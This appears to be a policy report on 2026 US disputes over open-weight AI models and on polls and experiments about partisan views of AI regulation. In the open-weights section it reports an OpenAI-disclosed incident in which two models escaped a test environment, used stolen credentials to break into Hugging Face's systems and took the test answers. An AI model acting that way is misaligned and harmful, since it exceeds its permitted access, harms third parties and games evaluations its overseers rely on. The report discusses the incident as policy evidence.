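Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but added their names that weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total at more than 270 the next day, including Amazon and SpaceX. Talk of banning Chinese models had prompted the letter, but it does not mention China or Kimi K3.

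The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. They argue that open models let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch, and that competition among many developers lowers prices. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. These benefits are real, but the objection Widder, Whittaker and West made in 2023 still applies, because several signatories sell or rent out the chips needed to run any downloaded model.

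The letter also presents openness as a way to improve safety. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. An incident OpenAI disclosed that month supports their argument. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Yet OpenAI could then deactivate the research system and restrict access to it, which no one could have done with a model whose weights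 were already public.

The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is plausible for computer networks, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. The letter does not cover biological weapons, where Dario Amodei thought attackers would have a strong advantage. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

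The signatories ask for more computing power for researchers, shared training data and no "premature restrictions". They do not say what a model would have to be able to do for a restriction not to be premature. People with very different views of the danger could therefore sign the letter, but it gives officials little help in deciding whether to restrict a particular model.

### Anthropic's three requests

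Anthropic was soon the most prominent company missing from the list. On a podcast that weekend, Sacks said it "doesn't want to have the competition". Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition. But he wrote that a ban would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

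His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. Open weights do not affect that danger, since the government could keep its best model secret. He also feared that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open models might carry more of this risk than closed ones. He asked for three measures.

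Amodei's first proposal is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, so he argues that its models cannot overtake American ones without foreign chips. The obvious objection is that Kimi K3 came close to the frontier while export controls were in force, so Moonshot either got banned chips anyway or didn't need them. Amodei can answer that he asked for better enforcement and claimed only that China could not get ahead. But a model a few months behind the best American one may still be misused in the ways he fears.

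Amodei also asks for action against "industrial-scale distillation", which he says lets Chinese labs build much better models than their chips would allow. Sacks and Masnick both object that AI companies trained on other people's books and articles without permission, so they are poorly placed to call it theft when others train on their models' outputs. Sacks considers copying a company's weights to be theft of software, but not training on its model's answers. He wants companies to strengthen their safeguards and enforce their terms of service instead.

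A crackdown on distillation could affect innocent companies, which is a stronger objection than the charge of hypocrisy. That charge does not settle whether large-scale distillation harms American security. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Sacks's example of Cursor, an American start-up that further trained a Chinese open model on its own data. If the government treated such models as stolen goods, developers might avoid them before anyone had proved an accusation. An expert also told O'Brien of the Associated Press that companies struggle to pick out unauthorised distillation from a vast number of legitimate requests. Amodei's position on the remedy was closer to the Nvidia letter's than the public quarrel suggested, since both favoured targeted legal measures over a general ban.

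The third request is for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. American law cannot compel a lab in Beijing to submit a model, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a partial solution, letting models into the American market only if they pass. This would bind companies that want American customers, but it would not stop attackers from downloading a model privately.

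Even a neutral test could put open models at a disadvantage, because their developers cannot add filters or monitor users after release. Masnick writes in his headline that Anthropic opposes a ban but wants to "ban everything that makes them good". Amodei replies that testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, and that new training methods may make them safer. The government tests of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, give him some support because the results were fairly reassuring.

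### "Pacing the Frontier"

The day after Anthropic's statement, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, who supports the petition, reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

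*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The table compares the four companies with the most signatories.

| Company | Nvidia letter | Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | 533 |
| OpenAI | Signed after first staying out | 330 |
| Google | Signed after first staying out | 191 |
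| Meta | Among the first signatories | 62 |

It was consistent to sign both documents, because the Nvidia letter is about access to existing models and the petition is about how fast companies build new ones. But the two aims could conflict later, because a slowdown would be harder to enforce if anyone could download a model capable of automating AI research. Meta's leaders disagreed publicly. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' public statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

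The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* describes three objections to the petition. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but the petition asks for international tools for that reason. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Others suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would protect them from new competitors.

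Sacks took up Sinofsky's point in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. One answer is competition law, which Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, had mentioned in July. Companies that agree with rivals to delay products may be breaking it. Sacks's question has more force against a single company, which can legally delay its own model without a petition.

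The lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws also asked the companies to act, but because they took the danger seriously. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. By then Sacks was disputing that the alarm was sincere. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the petition. The reason for Coxon's resignation has no bearing on whether companies can control an automated research process.

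### Republicans on both sides

The administration's officials and advisers disagreed about Chinese open models. Bessent and Greer emphasised theft. Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated American companies that used Chinese models. Sacks wanted developers to keep using them, and said branding the models as stolen would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". He argued that a Chinese model running on an American company's computers sends no data to China and is "not a Chinese model anymore".

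Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Swanson (2026) supported open models in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*. He called a partnership between the government and large AI companies "under the guise of safety" the ultimate threat, and said that competition is often the best regulation. The signatories of the Nvidia letter included 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. joined in 2024.

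Dean Ball and Sacks, who had both helped shape Trump's AI policy, also took opposite sides. According to a podcast summary in StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief*, Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, argued for spreading regulatory "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) about Chinese open-weight models. Sacks replied that this would corrode the rule of law. Ball and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, both signed "Pacing the Frontier".

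The older complaint about "woke" AI played only a small part. On 18 July Sacks reportedly used the phrase "woke lobotomized models". "Lobotomized" is a common insult for models that safety training has made evasive. Open weights let users change a model's politics. Thomson Reuters, for example, said it had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. But anyone who wants a model free of political adjustment has little reason to trust an unmodified Chinese one, since American testers had found that DeepSeek's models repeated claims favoured by the Communist Party.

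### Critics outside the administration

Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt and is hostile to the administration, agreed with Sacks on almost every practical point. He compared the talk of a ban to the campaign against TikTok and called the theft charge "nonsense". His main argument was that an open model would probably become a base for future software, as Linux, a free operating system, did for much of the internet. If America restricted open models, he argued, developers would build on foreign ones instead.

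Scott (2026) made a more radical criticism in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published by the left-wing news site Truthout. He thought the Nvidia letter would spread AI through the economy and public life, while "Pacing the Frontier" could make the few companies at the frontier indispensable to writing its rules. In his view, both documents lead to the same concentration of power. His warning about who would design a slowdown is fair, but it is not an argument against having one, and a government could give the job to independent scientists.

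Some Democrats had practical reasons to defend Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Federal policy since August

Three people familiar with the White House's unpublished August framework for reviewing advanced models said it would not apply to open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, in which nothing in the text restricts open models after their release. The difference matters because reviewing an open model is effective only before its release.

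An exemption made some sense while open models were less capable than the best closed ones. The 2024 NTIA report similarly advised against restricting open weights for the time being, though it also recommended that the government evaluate the most capable open models. If open models catch up, a rule that exempts them for being open will leave out models as dangerous as those it covers.

In September, members of Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This approach would let Republicans support openness while opposing China. It depends on American companies producing good alternatives to Chinese models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron.

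The administration was also considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from 20 November, says officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service but said its AI ran "overwhelmingly" on American models. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not whether the company had tested it or where the company kept their data.

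Officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a model marketplace for developers, were Chinese. A federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### Interests and frames

Commercial interests predict most companies' positions fairly well. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and free models give it more customers. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run them. DoorDash, which signed the Nvidia letter, sends some of its internal tasks to Kimi. SpaceX also signed, and it now owns the maker of Cursor, which built a coding model on a version of Kimi. Anthropic, which has published no open models, did not sign.

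OpenAI and Google fit this account less well, since both mainly sell closed models. But they had little to lose by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish weights, and staying out had brought bad publicity. Self-interest poorly explains why employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", since their employers profit from moving quickly. Amodei's motives are harder to judge. He opposed a ban that he admitted would help his company, but the chip controls and action against distillation that he favors would also hold back its Chinese rivals. The policies that address his stated fears are mostly the ones that serve Anthropic's interests, so this dispute cannot show which of the two guided him.

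The frames are less useful for predicting people's positions, because opponents shared them. Sacks and Bessent both appealed to American leadership but reached different conclusions about Chinese models. Sacks, Masnick and Scott all accused AI companies of presenting self-interest as safety, though they agreed on little else. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) identifies a more basic disagreement, over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. The answer depends partly on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between computer networks and biology.

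The words officials chose affected which remedies they discussed. A foreign company breaks no American law by publishing a good model, but once officials described the model as stolen, sanctions became an obvious response. Four months later, though, the accusation had not led to sanctions. By then many American businesses were saving money with Chinese models, and the administration did not want to provoke them or Beijing.

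## What polls show about party differences

Officials, investors and campaigners have spent four years tying AI to one party or the other, but public opinion has only partly split along party lines. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried about AI, and majorities of both usually wanted more regulation. They differed most when asked to judge the government or a named politician.

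People who cite these polls often confuse concern about AI with support for regulating it, trust in the government to regulate it, or enthusiasm for its development. A person can fear AI and still oppose new rules, or want rules but expect the current government to write bad ones. The table gives one question on each of these four attitudes. The figures on concern and trust come from two Pew Research Center surveys, of 5,023 and 3,605 adults, described in Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The figures on regulation come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, and those on enthusiasm come from the Axios Harris poll, reported by Axios (2026).

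| Quantity | Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Support for regulation | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Trust | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 |
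| Enthusiasm | Opinion of AI more positive in the past year | Axios, May 2026 | 35% | 44% | 9 |

### Concern about AI

When Pew first asked in 2021, 31 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats, but their share fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025, narrowing the gap between the parties from 13 points to 1.

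Democrats may be overtaking Republicans in concern about AI, rather than the two parties settling into agreement. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. AIPI sampled people who had signed up for online surveys, while Pew recruits from randomly chosen home addresses, so their results do not form a trend. But Annenberg also found Democrats more pessimistic that summer, when 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans, but it cannot explain why Democrats grew more worried between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president.

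Many voters in both parties also worry about existential risk. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report an April 2025 survey in which 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed that AI would threaten humanity's future. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. AIPI got higher figures, 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans, but its question combined the claim that there "is a serious risk of losing control" with the claim that Congress should address it, so people who only wanted Congress to pay attention had to accept the first claim too.

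### Support for regulation

The party gap on regulation depends heavily on the question asked. The next table adds a Vanderbilt University poll, reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026); a survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and three questions from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which includes their full wording.

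| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| Formal safety review, rather than "light-touch oversight" | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% |
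| Mandatory guardrails, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| Support a formal safety review | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% | 66% |
| Favour regulating AI | Vanderbilt, via Axios, March 2026 | 56% | 61% |

Majorities of both parties favour regulation on every question. The widest gap between the parties, 24 points, is on a question that asks people to rate what the government has done. Democrats who dislike Trump have an extra reason to answer "too little", so part of that gap probably reflects disapproval of him. Annenberg asked 1,330 adults the question in the spring and repeated it in the summer, when the gap was 22 points. The share of all adults who answered "too little" rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance. In Navigator's polls, the share wanting more regulation rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026.

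AIPI asked the same people about a formal safety review in two ways. One version said White House officials were considering it and included the opponents' warning about red tape and government control. The other compared it to the review of new drugs. Democrats' support was 12 points higher in the second version, while Republicans' support hardly changed. The mention of the White House may have lowered Democrats' support, but the two versions differed in too many ways to be sure.

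Anyone reporting the poll could therefore choose how partisan to make it look. A *USA Today* story, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, gave only the version with a 12-point gap. AIPI used the version with a 2-point gap in its own report, under the heading "Partisan differences are negligible". AIPI also said that the widest party gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, but its own figures include a 17-point gap. When the only alternative was no regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose a temporary ban on building more powerful systems.

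Eichen and fellow political scientists likewise called the parties "of one mind" on regulation despite a 12-point gap. They report no significant party difference after adjusting for ideology, age and other traits. But most Democrats are to the left of most Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party difference.

Results can also depend on how pollsters define party affiliation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 72 percent of independents thought the government had done too little. A later Annenberg report gives 61 percent for the same spring survey, apparently because the center had changed whom it counted as independent.

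Advocacy groups commission many polls on AI and tend to ask about the dangers that concern them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards, surveyed about 750 Republican voters in May 2026. ARI (2026) found that 71 percent wanted the law to require independent testing of the most advanced systems, and 82 percent agreed that "Big Tech companies" should not be allowed to "police themselves", a phrase that makes disagreement sound foolish. In a January 2026 poll by FIRE, a free-speech group, 72 percent were concerned about AI laws that could criminalize criticism of officials. The same person could sincerely hold all these views, so a politician who quoted only one group's poll would leave out some of voters' concerns. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, the lobbyist Mark Beall cited concern in contested districts as a reason for "AI legislation now", although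 voters can worry about AI without supporting a particular bill.

### Republican voters and Trump's policies

Even allowing for the wording, Republican voters do not seem to share Trump's preference for voluntary measures. AIPI began its survey eight days after he signed the June order on early access to models. Among Republicans, 62 percent preferred a required review and 24 percent a voluntary one. Only 20 percent of Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI, compared with 16 percent of Democrats. AIPI did not tell respondents which policies Trump had chosen, and some Republicans might have answered differently if they had known.

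Voters divide by party over whether to work with other countries on AI regulation. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. AIPI found a smaller difference, with 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supporting shared international standards, but its question did not offer acting alone as the alternative. A proposal like "Pacing the Frontier", which depends on an international effort, may therefore meet more Republican resistance than a domestic testing law.

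### Trust in the government and the parties

About two months after Trump took office, Pew found that Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. The gap may reflect who was president more than views about AI. The same respondents' answers about the European Union support this interpretation. Among Democrats, 54 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, more than trusted the United States, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans, including most Democrats and independents, doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. Republicans were divided.

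The largest party gap appears when a question names politicians. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so, a difference of 65 points. Annenberg calls the issue relatively unpolarized because this was the smallest gap among eight issues, and 22 percent of each party thought Harris would have done about the same. But although Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that rules were needed, this gap was still more than twice as wide as the one on whether the government had done too little.

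Polls from autumn 2026 conflict over which party voters prefer on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 percent of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 29 percent the Republicans. Another 16 percent had no opinion, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the other six issues in the poll, such as health care and immigration.

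Disapproval of Trump's record on AI has not clearly led to confidence in the Democrats. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

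### Enthusiasm for AI companies and data centres

Republicans have become warmer than Democrats toward AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but it was only 1 point for Anthropic. Forty percent of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. These differences suggest that views of the industry are becoming more partisan, though neither party is eager for faster progress. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

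Opposition to new data centres has grown in both parties, while views of AI have changed little. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Over the same months, the share of all adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between the parties in the places that voted to restrict data centres in November (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

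### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Two older surveys allow a comparison between voters and officeholders. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, and both surveys came before Biden's order and SB 1047.

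The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The gap halved from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT is a likely reason but cannot rule out others. The 16-point gap is close to the 12 points that Eichen and colleagues found among the public in 2025, though they asked about "strict" regulation.

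Like voters, the officials also agreed more about AI's effects than about what to do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy, including audits of hiring software and rules to make AI safe and fair. About half of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The officials ran towns and counties, where party leaders in Washington have less influence, so their views are a poor guide to how members of Congress would vote.

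### Open-weight models and unsettled opinions

Pollsters have paid little attention to open-weight models. Annenberg did not ask about them in either of its 2026 surveys, and the 2024 polls on SB 1047 mentioned open-source developers only as part of the case against the bill. In an AIPI poll, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans said they cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies than about giving developers freedom to innovate. The question did not mention open release or its benefits, so the result does not show that either party's voters oppose open models.

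These polls also don't show how many people have no view on open weights, but the number is probably large, because many people were unsure about easier questions than whether a company should publish its weights. In Annenberg's spring survey, 33 percent were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI regulation (28 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans). Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that a third of adults were not sure whether America or China was ahead in AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

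Many people have a general attitude to AI but no opinion on particular policies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and called AI "not a polarized issue", as it had in 2022. That may be partly because few people have had to take a side. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, so many people changed their answers within about four months. Agreement across party lines could weaken if the parties took clear and opposite positions.

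AI also had little influence on how people said they voted in November 2026. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* event that AI came last among the reasons voters gave, at 1 percent. Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Because so few voters cited AI, politicians may lose few votes by ignoring their own voters' wish for stricter rules. This helps explain how Trump could keep his agreements with AI companies voluntary when most Republicans preferred requirements.

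## Experiments on frames and party cues

Polls can show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about an AI policy, but they seldom show why. People might be reacting to the policy itself, the pollster's wording, or the politicians they associate with the policy. Researchers can separate these causes by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. Several have done this for AI, mostly with messages about its benefits and risks. Fewer have linked AI to a party in the descriptions, and those who did mostly measured something other than support for a policy.

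### What random assignment adds

The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) polled people about a bill in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. It then told the Democrats among them that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, and asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. Comparing the two sets of answers would not show the effect of Trump's name, because only Democrats answered the second question, they had already answered the first, and the second was about what their leaders should do rather than their own view.

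In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants see Trump's name. The groups are then alike on average in age, party and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans whether they support a law requiring safety tests for powerful AI models. Half of each party, chosen at random, reads only a description of the law. The other half also reads that Democratic leaders support it and Republican leaders oppose it. These results are invented:

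| | Support without the cue | Support with the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| Republicans | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Party gap | 10 points | 24 points | +14 points |

The effect on each party is its support with the cue minus its support without it. The change in the party gap is the difference between the two effects, 4 − (−10) = 14 points. Support among all 2,000 people falls by only 3 points, from 65 to 62 percent, so researchers who looked only at the average would miss most of the cue's effect.

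The change in the gap is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because it combines the sampling errors of four percentages. With 500 people behind each percentage, the margin of error is about 6 points for the effect on either party and about 8 points for the change in the gap. The rise among Democrats could therefore be due to chance, and the true widening of the gap could be from about 6 to 22 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. An experiment with two thousand participants can measure an average effect fairly well and still fail to detect a modest change in the gap between the parties.

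### Messages about benefits and risks

In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans one of two mock news articles of roughly 400 words. One described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described the harm it could do in the same areas. Another 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

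The article on risks lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects by 0.80 points, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. But it raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the article on benefits did not significantly lower it.

The experiment has a flaw that could affect all these numbers. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article. The people who remained in the other two groups were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the controls, which partly undoes the random assignment. The published results also list identical effects for two different questions, which suggests a copying error.

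Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. Some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it consumes as much as whole countries do, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points after the negative text and fell by 4 after the positive one, and the fall could be due to chance. The rise is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction.

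The scales differ, so effects are given here as shares of each scale's length. The negative messages moved beliefs by 13 percent in the first experiment and 15 percent in the second, but moved support for regulation by only about 3 percent in both. One likely reason for the smaller effect on support is that people already favoured regulation. Brodeur's control group averaged 42 on the regulation question but only 9 on AI's environmental effect, so there was less room for a warning to raise support.

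Opinions on policy moved more when the message was closely related to the policy. Support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points after people read that AI can make buildings more efficient. A frame may therefore shift opinion more on a specific measure that people have not considered than on regulation in general.

### A politician's statement, two months later

The largest of these experiments is also the best evidence on how long the effects last. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. In one version the politician expected new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In another the politician expected fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect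 workers. A third version combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The statements changed that share as follows:

| Statement | Change in the share wanting intervention |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |

A real speech would probably have smaller effects, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and few voters study a politician's words that closely.

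The statements did not push people's views further apart. The optimistic one mainly affected people who had been pessimistic about AI, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. The effects did not differ significantly between left and right, or between countries.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a petition on the subject. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that "politicizing AI" makes people less likely to act. That goes further than their evidence, because the politician in the statements belonged to no party and had no opponent. People might respond quite differently to a dispute between parties they already have strong feelings about.

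About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. The groups no longer differed in how many people wanted politicians to intervene or in support for any specific policy. If the participants were evenly divided, each group had about 750 people, enough to probably detect the original 6.7-point effect but not one half that size. So the effect had probably shrunk a great deal, though some of it may have survived. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government came between the two surveys and may have displaced it.

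The effect of a single message fades, which is a good reason to doubt that one speech or advertisement changes opinion for long. Participants read these statements only once, as with Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction, but voters have heard some labels for years.

### Whether the messenger matters

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source, telling half the participants who read about energy that the information came from a scientist and the other half that it came from a news outlet. The source affected only one of the many answers the researchers compared, a preference for AI-enabled refrigerators. But neither source belonged to a party, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond if the messenger were Trump or a Democratic senator.

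Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a test closer to the political dispute. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, describes it as a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. They randomly varied both the message and its source in a representative American survey. The messages covered racial bias in decision-making, job automation, and the social effects of large language models. The abstract mentions the "potential politicization" of the debate but gives no results.

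The design would let the researchers test whether people's reactions to a warning about racial bias depend on who gives it. It would be less useful for comparing bias with safety, because none of the three themes is about weapons or loss of control.

### Safety, bias and a better society

Some politicians and campaigners in the disputes over AI believed that Republicans would accept rules about dangerous capabilities but reject rules about bias. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about both in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

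| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

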